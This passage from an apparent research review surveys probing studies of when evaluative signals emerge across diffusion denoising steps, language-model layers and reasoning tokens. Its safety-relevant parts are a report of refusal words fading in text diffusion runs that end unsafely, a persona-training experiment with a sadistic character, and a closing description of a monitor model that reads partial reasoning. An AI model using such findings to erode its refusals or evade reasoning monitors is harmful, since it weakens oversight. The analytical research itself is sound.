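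The answer is the rate at which a noisy image gains information about the feature as the noise decreases. To compare noise levels that differ by large factors, the researchers use a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the rate by γ:

information rate = ½ × γ × (error without the feature − error with it)

For example, if γ is 0.25 and the errors are 0.80 and 0.72, the rate is ½ × 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.01 nats per unit of log γ (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Under very heavy noise, γ is so small that the rate is near zero. When the noise is light, the feature is already obvious from the image, so giving the network the feature no longer lowers its error. The rate peaks in between, at the noise level where the feature emerges fastest.

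Related features share information. For example, a dog's outline indicates much about its class. Pan and colleagues therefore added features one at a time and measured what each contributed beyond the earlier ones. They used photographs from 485 classes and three features: the class, a mask marking the area the object covers, and the edges within the mask.

In a model that works directly on pixels, the mask emerged earlier than the class, under heavier noise, and more strongly. This contradicts the idea that a diffusion model determines what to draw before where to draw it. In VAVAE, which compresses images into a representation partly matched to that of a vision model, the class came first, but the mask and edges overlapped. Only RAE, which uses the features of the vision model DINOv2 directly, had three separate stages: class, mask, then edges. These peaked when the mixture was roughly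 13%, 20% and 29% image, with the rest noise. Presumably a vision model's features differ so much between classes that heavy noise does not hide the difference, whereas pixels can differ greatly even between two images of dogs.

In RAE, the class still peaked first when the researchers added the mask before it, though both peaks moved to slightly heavier noise. A version of the model with 132 million parameters instead of 842 million had the same peaks once its training was well advanced. The method assumes that the trained networks remove noise about as well as possible. Its results are averages over many images, so a particular image may follow a different order.

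None of the three features is evaluative, but the result also matters for evaluative labels. People may find a picture beautiful for its subject, composition or texture, and these can emerge in a different order in different generators. An onset measured in Stable Diffusion may not hold even approximately for a model that represents images in another way. The same calculation would work for human ratings if one of the networks received the image's rating as an input.

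The measure is also an upper bound on how much information a probe can extract from a noised image. A linear probe may extract much less, so the peak of the information rate does not mark when the information first appears.

### Features that arise late

Much of what a denoiser represents at one step carries over to the next, which makes it hard to see what is new. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) removed the part that carries over. They recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in a 50-step run, about ten steps apart, for 50,000 images. Predicting that each activation would equal the previous one explained 57% of the variation at the later points, and a fitted linear map from one point to the next explained 67%.

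They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the remainder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of 3,840. Each feature covered the whole run, so they could see when it contributed something the linear map did not predict. For 21% of the features, the largest contribution came in the last two of the five intervals. One of these late features responded to necklaces on display busts, and its match to the image grew over the final steps.

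In the same kind of autoencoder trained on the raw activations, only 3% of features peaked that late. The share of late features therefore depends heavily on whether the method counts everything present at a step or only what is new. A researcher who looks at raw activations could easily conclude that everything about a model's output is determined in the early steps.

To check the timing, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt partway through the run, much as Sammani and colleagues did. The test used 290 pairs of prompts and four possible points for the change. The five features that changed most identified the right point in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for both guessing and the autoencoder trained on raw activations. When the second prompt was in place from the start, the method correctly placed 260 of 290 changes in the first interval. The test shows that the features reflect when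 a change enters the layer, but not that the model uses them. None of the features has a known connection with quality or preference.

The study's activations formed two blocks, which may indicate what the missing matrices would show. Activations from roughly the first 10 to 15 steps resembled one another, and those from all the later steps differed from one another mainly in scale. A change of scale doesn't affect AUROC, so a probe trained at step 20 might well work at step 45 and fail at step 5. This guess is based on overall similarity, which may not hold for the few directions that matter to a given label.

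### Answers that settle early in text diffusion

Text diffusion models usually start from a row of masked positions instead of random noise. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position, and the sampler keeps, or commits, some of these predictions and masks the rest again. In the standard procedure, committed tokens stay fixed. Predictions for the masked positions can change at every step, and researchers can read them without a probe.

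In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tracked these predictions as LLaDA-8B worked on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they recorded how far through the run the predicted answer first matched the correct one.

| Which predictions the sampler keeps | Correct by 25% of the run | Correct by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The most confident | 7.9% | 24.2% |
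| The most confident, with "Answer:" added near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random ones | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The timing varies greatly with the sampling procedure even though the model and the problems are the same, so when the answer appears depends on both the model and the sampler. The first and third rows also differ in block size. With confident choices, the sampler filled the text in blocks of 32 tokens, while with random choices it treated all 256 tokens as one block.

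The percentages may also make answers look more settled than they are. Li and colleagues counted only runs that ended with the correct answer, so the table leaves out runs that found the answer and then lost it. They also recorded the first time a prediction matched the correct answer, which can happen by chance. They report that up to 99% of answers on a multiple-choice test were correct by the halfway point, but a prediction that kept changing among four letters would soon land on the right one. However, they note that answer tokens generally changed less often than the reasoning tokens around them.

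The model's confidence is closer to evaluative information than a correct prediction alone, because nothing about the prediction indicates that it is correct. Li and colleagues measure confidence as the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer. Their method, Prophet, fills in all remaining tokens at once when the gap is large enough, and it requires a larger gap early in the run than late. It needed up to 3.4 times fewer steps with little loss of accuracy. Confidence is therefore useful for predicting whether further steps will change the answer, which is a narrower question than whether the answer is right.

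Further steps can also make the text worse. Li and colleagues mention concurrent work that averages a model's predictions over many steps to raise its accuracy, which can help if the last step has lost a correct answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, measured how often correct text was lost in cases where they knew the right text. They took working programs, replaced one token so that the program failed its tests, and had text diffusion models try to repair it. At each step, the sampler masked every token the model gave a probability of 0.9 or less, and the model predicted those tokens again.

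Dream-7B repaired 77.6% of the programs after one denoising step but only 73.2% after four, because the extra steps overwrote correct tokens. Two other models improved with more steps, one of them from 14.3% to 25.1%.

The cause seems to be that confidence is a poor guide to which token is wrong. Dream-7B gave correct tokens an average probability 0.58 higher than wrong ones, but the wrong token had the lowest probability in the program in only 9.4% of cases and was among the lowest five in 59%. A few correct tokens with very low probabilities are enough to hide the error, despite the gap in averages. Zhang and colleagues introduced the errors themselves, so their results do not show how often a model loses a correct answer during normal generation.

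*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tracked words typical of refusals in the predictions of two text diffusion models given harmful requests. These words were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of the denoising steps, and they lasted much longer in runs that ended safely.

| Model | Mean duration in safe runs | Mean duration in unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 21.3 steps | 7.4 steps |
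| Dream-7B | 18.8 steps | 4.9 steps |

In the unsafe runs, the refusal signal appeared in the model's predictions and then disappeared. The model may still have represented the request as harmful, since Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A probe trained on the activations at each step could show whether information about harm remained after the refusal words disappeared. A run ends safely largely because the refusal words stay in the text, so a long duration is part of that outcome and doesn't predict it.

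### The missing matrix

None of these studies reports a full temporal generalization matrix for an evaluative label across denoising steps. The table grades what they provide instead.

| Study | Evidence about timing | Evidence about format | Compares outputs of one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | Strong, from real runs | None | Yes, when choosing candidates |
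| *Diffusion Probe* | Moderate, from real runs | One row without its diagonal | Not in its correlations |
| Wu and colleagues | Moderate; small gains in real runs | One flexible readout for all levels | Yes |
| *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* | Indirect, from noised images | Partial transfer between levels | Yes |
| Braunstein and colleagues | Linear score curves, for the prompt only | None | No |
| Li and colleagues | Output predictions, from successful runs | None | No |
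| Wang and colleagues | Output predictions | None | No |

The missing experiment is feasible with an open image generator:

1. Choose 200 prompts and generate 20 pictures from each, with a sampler that adds no randomness after the start. Save one layer's activations at 25 noise levels during these real runs.
2. Have people compare pictures of the same prompt, and label the ten they like best as good and the other ten as poor. Every prompt then has equal numbers of each, so a probe that recognises only the prompt gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5.
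3. Average the activations over the positions in the picture and subtract each prompt's mean at each noise level. Divide the prompts into five folds, keeping all pictures of a prompt together.
4. Train a linear probe at each noise level and test it at all 25 on the held-out prompts, comparing only pictures of the same prompt.
5. Rebuild the matrix many times with the labels shuffled within each prompt.
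6. As a baseline, turn the model's estimate of the clean image at each level into a picture and let an automatic evaluator rank the previews.

Each test fold has 4,000 pairs of good and poor pictures, 100 for each of 40 prompts. The matrix has 625 cells. The main expenses are the 4,000 pictures and the human comparisons. Fitting the probes takes little computation.

If quality follows the same two-block pattern as Stable Diffusion's activations, the matrix should have a small square of high scores for the first quarter of the run and a large one for the rest, with low scores between them. A single square starting about a fifth of the way through the run would mean the signal Probe-Select detects is already in its final format at that point. If the diagonal stays near 0.5 until late in the run while the nonlinear predictors succeed early, the information is present early but becomes linearly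 readable only late. Repeating the test on noised copies of the same 4,000 pictures would show whether that method, which takes less compute, gives the same onset.

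## Layers of a language model

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tracked Gemma-3-27B's preferences among tasks through the model's 62 layers. It provides the full matrix for layers, for at least one evaluative label, while the equivalent for denoising steps is missing.

### Preferences that are readable before their format settles

The label comes from the model's own choices between pairs of tasks. The researchers drew 6,000 tasks from five public sources, including real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful prompts. They gave every task a utility, a score fitted so that the differences between scores match the choices as closely as possible. In this type of model, called Thurstonian, a task's appeal varies from one choice to the next around its utility μ, with a standard deviation of σ. The predicted choices are

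chance of choosing task i over task j = Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²) )

If σ is 1 for both tasks, the model should choose the task with a utility 1.4 points higher about 84% of the time.

The probe predicts a task's utility from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. At layer 2, the earliest layer tested, its predictions for held-out tasks already correlated at about 0.6 with the measured utilities. The correlation rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, reached 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly up to layer 59. Because the correlation was already substantial at layer 2, a rule for finding the layer where preference information first appears would return layer 2.

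The format took much longer to settle. A probe trained at one layer works well at another only when both layers are at about layer 26 or later. In the first two-fifths of the model, preferences are therefore readable, but in a format that later changes.

However, the early and late probes may use different information. A task's topic is a strong predictor of its utility, since the default assistant avoids harmful requests, and topic is easy to identify from the words. At layer 32, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe did almost as well as the original on familiar topics but failed on topics left out of its training data. The activations therefore contain other directions that predict preferences only through topic, and a probe at layer 2 may depend on such directions. Part of the apparent change of format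 could therefore be a change from information about the task to an evaluation of it.

### The same tasks under other personas

Giving the model a different persona changes its preferences but not the task's wording, which helps to separate the two. The researchers wrote prompts for six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character, and measured each one's choices. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's. A probe trained only on the assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243 from activations recorded under the evil prompt, so it was not just predicting the assistant's preferences.

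In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona's activations, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict. The average correlation was about 0.44 at each of the five layers tested, from 25 to 53. The test did not include earlier layers, so it is unknown whether a probe from layer 2 would follow a change of persona or continue to track the topic.

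The personas only partly share a format. When a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, and neither was the assistant, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and only 0.43 with the second's. Sharing nearly disappeared when the researchers trained a sadistic character into the weights of the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe trained on the assistant had a correlation of 0.94 on the assistant and −0.10 on the sadist, while the probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.71 on the sadist and 0.05 on the assistant. Gemma's probe scores showed a preference for harmful tasks under the evil prompt, but in Qwen the gap between harmless and harmful tasks only narrowed.

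Interventions on Gemma indicate that the model uses this information in its middle layers. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. At layer 23, changing the amount added from −6% to +6% of the typical activation length raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%, while random directions had no effect. The intervention worked mainly at layers 17 to 26. The researchers also replaced the activation at the end of the user's message with one from a run that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, but almost never before layer 25 or from layer 35 on.

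Preferences are readable at layer 2, can be steered at the task's own tokens from layer 17, and are part of a decision at the end of the message by about layer 28. They are still readable at layer 59, although changing the end-of-message token stops affecting the choice many layers earlier. Layers below 17 may also use preferences, because the researchers steered each layer with the direction from its own probe, and an early probe that reads topic would be a poor guide to what the model uses.

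Removing the direction left 98 to 99% of choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it. In a small pilot on Qwen, steering moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, although the probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen. The causal window has therefore been shown only in Gemma.

### Pleasantness that seems to vanish

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports a different pattern. To get one vector per emotion at every layer, the researchers averaged the model's activations over nine short stories for each of 171 emotions, then removed the components that dominate in neutral text. They used principal component analysis, rather than a probe trained on human ratings, to find the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most. They then measured how well the emotions' positions along that direction matched their rated pleasantness.

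In Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, the correlation peaked at layer 16, about 38% of the way through. The paper also gives layer 13 as the peak for the same set of stories, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was close to zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the last layers. In Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, the correlation by contrast stayed near zero until layer 17, passed 0.60 at layer 21 and remained high.

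The researchers then compared layers in two ways. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the same emotions are close together at both layers. If A and B are the tables of emotion vectors at two layers, with the average vector subtracted from each, then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 for identical arrangements, and rotating either one does not change it. The other measure is the cosine between the two layers' pleasantness directions, which a rotation does change.

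In Gemma, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers, so the overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed while pleasantness seemed to disappear. But the cosines reached only about 0.55 even between neighbouring layers in Gemma, and did not exceed 0.49 between any two layers of Apertus on its own stories. The study concludes that neither model encodes pleasantness along a consistent axis.

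A small change can produce such a collapse. Suppose emotions differ in only two unrelated ways, pleasantness, with a variance of 1.2, and sociality, with a variance of 1.0. The first principal component is pleasantness, and its correlation with the ratings is 1. If the two variances are swapped two layers later, the first component becomes sociality and the correlation drops to 0. Pleasantness is still almost as easy to read, and CKA between the two layers is (1.2 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 1.2)/(1.2² + 1.0²), or 0.98.

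The collapse in Gemma may therefore mean only that pleasantness stopped being the largest difference among the emotions. But high CKA doesn't prove that the model still represents pleasantness. If a layer has ten equally strong features, deleting one leaves CKA at 0.95, while deleting a dominant feature would lower it much more. A probe trained on the ratings at layer 18 would test this directly.

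The low cosines are also weak evidence that the axis changes. Nine stories per emotion give noisy vectors, and without a split-half check it is hard to tell whether the axis changes or is just measured unreliably. The study says that the directions in Apertus may be noise. The results also depend on the stories, since the correlation in Gemma stayed higher after the peak when Gemma had written them.

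Other measurements suggest the collapse is not typical. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, used the same 171 emotions but 205,200 stories. Two-thirds of the way through six models of the older Gemma 2 family, the first component correlated with rated pleasantness at between 0.71 and 0.78. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the arrangement of 17 emotions with human ratings of pleasantness and arousal. The match was statistically significant in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and in 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, including the last 14.

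### Wording as the source of early results

The earliest onset comes from *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, a study of pain and pleasure by Bianco and Shiller (2026). They had Gemma-2-9B-it choose 1, 2 or 3 and told it that it would receive that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. These prompts gave the strength of the feeling as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" and "intense".

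After the first layer, a linear probe on the last token distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. A probe on that token could not have distinguished them any earlier, because the last token is the same in every prompt and its vector contains no information about pain until an attention step adds it from earlier words.

Little follows from the perfect score, however, because the templates produce only 36 different prompts, each activation has 3,584 numbers, and Bianco and Shiller scored each probe on the prompts they had fitted it to. They also report an AUROC of only 0.741 for a word-count classifier, which is too low for a fair baseline. One set of prompts contains "pain" where the other has "pleasure", so counting words should separate them perfectly.

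The strength of the feeling became readable later. Predictions from the vector passed between layers were best at layer 10 for pain and layer 12 for pleasure, where they explained about 65% of the variation. Bianco and Shiller also measured the correlation between an activation's position between pain and pleasure and the model's scores for the digits 2 and 3. It peaked at 0.985 in layers 12 and 13, one token before the end of the prompt. At the last token, though, the attention mechanism's output already had a correlation of 0.86 at layer 2. The study covered only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so the true peaks may be in later layers.

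Information that can be read from the model may have no effect on its choices. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, the model always chose 3. It switched to 2 in about 98% of trials when the prompt gave the strength of the pleasure as a number, but in only one of 400 trials when the prompt described it in words.

Steering the model strongly towards pleasure made it favour 2 over 3 more when applied at layers 10 to 12, 14 and 15, but less at layer 13. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the model changes how it encodes the information between layers. But weak steering had almost no effect at any layer, so the reversal may come from activations that the model never produces by itself.

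Hollowell measured how much of an early signal comes from the words alone by building the emotion vectors from the model's word table, which lists the starting vector of every token, without running any layers. These vectors had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.51 with rated pleasantness, so the words alone explained about a quarter of the variation, while the vectors from two-thirds depth explained 50 to 61%. Arousal was not significantly related to the word vectors in any of the six models.

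Another way to test the influence of wording is to remove emotion words. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion only through the situation. One suggests grief with a table set for two, an untouched plate and a small urn. Each scene had a neutral counterpart on the same subject. In six models, probes still separated emotional from neutral scenes with a perfect AUROC of 1.000, reached in early layers. Compared with texts that contained emotion words, the AUROC for identifying which of eight emotions was present fell by 4.6 to 6.7% in the smallest models and by 1.1 to 1.9% in the larger ones.

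Probes in early layers can therefore separate emotional from neutral text without words like "devastated". They may still rely on other words, since the word "urn" suggests grief almost as strongly. Keeman checked the scenes against fixed lists of emotion words, which is a weaker control than a word-count classifier trained on the scenes themselves. Separating emotional from neutral text also doesn't require telling good from bad, because joy and terror both count as emotional.

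### Bad news before good news

Evidence that value-relevant information appears in early layers can also come from an intervention. For *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) wrote 100 sets of three short messages. Each set had a good, a bad and a neutral message on the same topic, such as being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected by it, and receiving an email about it. Venkatesh gave the messages to three small models and scored their replies by comparing the probabilities of words like "congratulations" with those of words like "sorry" and "noted". Venkatesh then replaced the neutral message's activations with those from the good or bad message, one layer at a time.

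The layer with the largest effect on the score was typically 53 to 66% of the way through the model for good news and 14 to 27% for bad news. The difference was highly significant in all three models. Within topics, it was clear for academic and personal news but borderline for career news in two of the models.

To check that the models did more than recognise the topic, Venkatesh counted how often the good message raised the score and the bad one lowered it in the same set. This happened in 69, 80 and 85% of the sets. A model that responded only to the topic would move the score the same way both times. Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, but two unrelated random shifts would pass only 25% of the time, so the result is stronger than that comparison suggests. However, the test uses only the models' outputs, so we can learn little about layers from it. A model that responded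 only to the words "accepted" and "rejected" would also pass.

Venkatesh offers the same explanation for the early peak, suggesting that words like "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive enough to need little context. The study's method adds some doubt, because it defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score, and bad news should lower the score. The measure makes sense for bad news only if it ignores the sign of the change, and the definition doesn't specify whether it does. Also, most of the words on the negative side of the score are neutral, such as "okay" and "fine".

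The steering results support the claim about good news better than the claim about bad news. Adding the good-news direction to neutral messages made 92 to 100% of them score as more positive. The bad-news direction, taken from the early layers, had a weak effect in two models and the opposite of the expected effect in the third. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the early layers hold a general negative direction, though they may well contain the information that makes bad news recognisable.

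### Testing a late probe on early layers

None of the studies of emotion or pain tests a trained probe at another layer. The Greek word-order study by Zacharopoulos and colleagues shows how to do so with a single probe. Its label is not evaluative, only whether the subject or the verb comes first in a clause, but the procedure would work for any label:

1. Write pairs of sentences that contain the same words and differ only in the label. The main experiment used 128 sentences.
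2. Pool the data from layers 20 to 31 and train one probe on all of them together.
3. Apply this probe, unchanged, to each of the layers 0 to 19.
4. Use a cluster-based permutation test to find stretches of layers where the score is reliably above or below chance.

To check for leaks, the researchers also trained probes on the part of each sentence before the clause, where the word order is not yet known. These probes performed at chance at every layer.

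The below-chance scores on early layers, which suggested a reversed format, also appeared in two related models and with 1,024 sentences. But the late layers make a poor training set, since the scores of probes trained on them fell towards chance. The pooled probe mixes data from before and after the sign change around layer 22.

The same test for preferences in Gemma-3-27B would involve training one probe on layers 29 to 59 and applying it to layers 2 to 17. Because the directions in those two groups are almost at right angles, the correlation between the probe's output and the utilities should be near zero on the early layers, not clearly negative. That would mean a new format had replaced the old one, whereas the Greek result suggests the old one reversed. Pooling layers also reduces a matrix to one curve, which gives fewer chances for a false alarm but can't show where the format changed.

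### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the results by how much they show about format, with the strongest evidence first.

| Study | Label | Model | Onset | Peak | Format across layers | Evidence on format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* | The model's choices | Gemma-3-27B | Layer 2 or earlier | Layers 26–35 of 62 | Changes, then stable from about layer 26 | Full matrix |
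| Zacharopoulos and colleagues | Word order (not evaluative) | Llama-Krikri-8B | Early layers | Middle layers | Stable in layers 5–19, later reversed | Full matrix, but of four summary statistics |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Pleasantness | Gemma-4-E4B | Early layers | About layer 16 of 42 | Similar geometry, axis uncertain | Cosines and CKA |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Pleasantness | Apertus-8B | Layer 18 | Layers 23–31 of 32 | Axis uncertain | Cosines and CKA |
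| Bianco and Shiller | Pain or pleasure | Gemma-2-9B-it | First layer | At ceiling from the start | Not tested | Curve, without held-out prompts |
| Keeman | Emotional or neutral | Six models | Early layers | At ceiling from early layers | Not tested | Curve |
| Venkatesh | Effect of good or bad news on the reply | Three small models | Not measured | 53–66% of depth for good news, 14–27% for bad | Not tested | None; interventions only |

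Differences between labels explain some of the disagreement. Probes can detect whether a text mentions pain or contains emotion in very early layers, because this depends mostly on the text's words. How strong the feeling is, or which of two tasks the model will choose, depends on several parts of the prompt combined. Labels for human values are more like the labels for mentions of pain or emotion. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a text concerns values such as equality or courage. In six models, the probes' scores rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell or fluctuated. The labels record what a text is about, so the probes do not necessarily show whether the model regards anything in it as good.

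The models also differ. Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B were tested with the same stories and analysis, so their opposite profiles can't come from the label or the method, although the researchers can't say whether architecture or training explains the difference. Differences appear even within one family. Hollowell checked how highly each emotion's vector ranked that emotion's name among the 256,000 tokens the model can output. In the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the typical name was among the top few thousand from the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter models, it stayed outside the top 10,000 until layer 23 of 46, then entered in a single step. Size may not be the cause, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one but trained the largest from scratch.

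The method alone can change where information first seems to appear. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained small neural networks to distinguish seven categories of emotion at five depths, using the last token of each prompt.

| Share of the layers completed | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
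| 100% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Before the first layer, Zhang and Zhong's probe did no better than the 14.3% expected from guessing, while Hollowell found pleasantness in the word vectors alone. Both results are correct. They differ because Hollowell averaged over each story from its 50th token onward, whereas Zhang and Zhong read only the final token, which had not yet received any information from the words before it. "Layer 0" also means the input to the first layer in Zhang and Zhong but the output of that layer in Hollowell. Zhang and Zhong tested only five depths, so the information could first appear anywhere in the first quarter of their models' layers.

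## Steps of reasoning

The layer studies use activations from a finished text. With a reasoning model, researchers can also fit a probe at any of the hundreds or thousands of tokens it writes before answering. Much of this research is about predicting how likely an attempt is to succeed, because a reliable early forecast would let developers stop an attempt that is failing or whose answer has stopped changing.

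### Predicting whether an answer will be right

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,500 competition mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. Linear probes then used the model's activations at ten points between token 4 and token 512 to predict whether its final answer would be correct. The AUROC was already 0.84 after four tokens. Predictions based on the model's uncertainty about its next token and the length of the text never exceeded an AUROC of 0.59.

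Much of that early score could come from difficulty. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only the half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. After four tokens the probe scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, but these scores could also reflect difficulty, which varies within each half. Because the model answered each problem only once, the study can't separate difficulty from a forecast of whether that particular attempt would succeed. Bulut had the model attempt each problem repeatedly and found no such forecast at this point.

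David also capped every run at 512 tokens, which cut off 566 runs before they finished. If David counted those runs as wrong because they had no answer, the probe was partly predicting how much reasoning a problem needs.

The probe's score fell at later positions, which David attributes to a change in the sample. Runs on easy problems finish early, so the runs that reach late positions are mostly on hard problems and have wrong answers. The pooled AUROC then loses its easiest comparisons, those between a right answer to an easy problem and a wrong answer to a hard one. The probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within each half. A falling score at later positions is therefore weak evidence that information has faded, unless the same runs contribute to every point.

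Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and then try another approach, so one run can contain several answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small probe to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. They split the working into chunks wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, had another model judge the answer in each chunk, and trained the probe on the activation at the chunk's last token. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles.

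They then moved the reading point to before the answer. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway, 74% at the 95% mark and 79% at the end. Most of the gain came at the very beginning and the very end. The late gain makes sense, since the model has nearly written the answer by then. Differences in problem difficulty may again explain much of the early accuracy, because the scores pool all problems.

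### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for expected success in single entries of the activation, which they call neurons. They define the value of a point in the reasoning as the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. To estimate it, they stop a run at the end of a paragraph, generate several continuations and count the successes. Each paragraph then has a prediction error:

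prediction error = value after the paragraph − value before it

If three of ten continuations succeed when started before a paragraph and eight of ten succeed when started after it, the paragraph's prediction error is 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. A paragraph that contains a mistake usually has a negative prediction error. The full formula multiplies the first term by a discount factor, but the study sets this to 0.99999, which barely changes the result.

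The term "dopamine neurons" comes from an analogy with the brain, where these neurons respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported related signals in Llama 3 70B as it learned reward-based tasks from examples in its prompt. The prediction error is an attractive label for tracking value over time because it describes what changed during one attempt, and the question's difficulty largely cancels out because it stays the same throughout.

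To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a small network to predict value from a whole activation, then kept only the entries with the largest weights. Predictions from less than 1% of the entries were about as good as predictions from all of them. But many entries may carry the same information, so only a comparison with random sets of the same size would show whether these entries predict value better than others.

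Value neurons were modest predictors before the first reasoning token, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone reached 0.62, and it did better than the value neurons for the smallest model. At the last token of the response, the value neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

In the ablation experiments, the researchers set 1% of the entries in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero and measured its accuracy on mathematics problems. The intact model's accuracy was 75.2%.

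| Entries set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random entries | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Entries chosen by a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Entries chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

The model clearly needs these entries to solve mathematics problems, but that doesn't establish that they encode value, since removing anything essential to reasoning would have the same effect. Xu and colleagues argue that the effect is specific to reasoning because zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 left factual recall almost unchanged. But recall questions have short answers. If the damage caused an unrecoverable error at one token in 500, a five-token answer would avoid it 99% of the time and a 300-token solution only 55%. A long task that needs no reasoning,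 such as copying out a page of text, would be a better control.

If the entries do encode value, raising them should make the model behave as though it were succeeding, for instance by checking its work less and finishing sooner. Swapping in their values from a run that is going well would test this prediction, which zeroing them can't do. Zeroing may also push the model into a state that never occurs naturally. The researchers call the interventions preliminary and note that the selected entries may vary with the runs used for training and may overlap with unusually large entries.

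The evidence for dopamine neurons is weaker, because none of the ablations removes them. In the one related test, the researchers zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers and tracked entry 1517 of layer 5. Its peaks and troughs moved, while zeroing a random 20% changed little. The test covers only one entry, and the mathematics results had already shown that removing random entries does the model little harm.

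The correlation between predicted and actual prediction errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, but the way Xu and colleagues selected paragraphs may have inflated it. They kept only paragraphs that changed the value, or chance of success, by more than 0.3, so a value below 0.3 beforehand could only have risen and one above 0.7 could only have fallen. In those cases, a probe could get the direction right by detecting how well the run had been going, without detecting any surprise. The researchers subtracted each entry's average over the response, which should reduce this problem, but that average includes tokens the model had not yet written at that point.

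The best evidence comes from a test that compares continuations of the same reasoning. At each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates and the dopamine probe chose one. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative. Some of these figures look unreliable, because on one model majority voting, which usually helps, scored more than 12 points below random choice. Still, the probe probably detects something about individual steps. The dopamine analogy describes what the probe predicts, and Xu and colleagues say that it does not establish a biological correspondence. It is also unclear whether the model uses the signal as a prediction error.

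### When the answer is readable before the text reveals it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked a different label, the answer that the model will eventually give. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on multiple-choice questions with four options. One set, MMLU-Redux, mostly requires recalling facts. The other, GPQA-Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve. The researchers tried to predict the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning in three ways:

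- An attention probe computes a weighted average of one layer's activations over all the tokens so far, having learned which tokens to weight most, and predicts the answer from it.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning off and makes the same model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial text and names the answer the model seems to be heading for, or replies that it can't tell.

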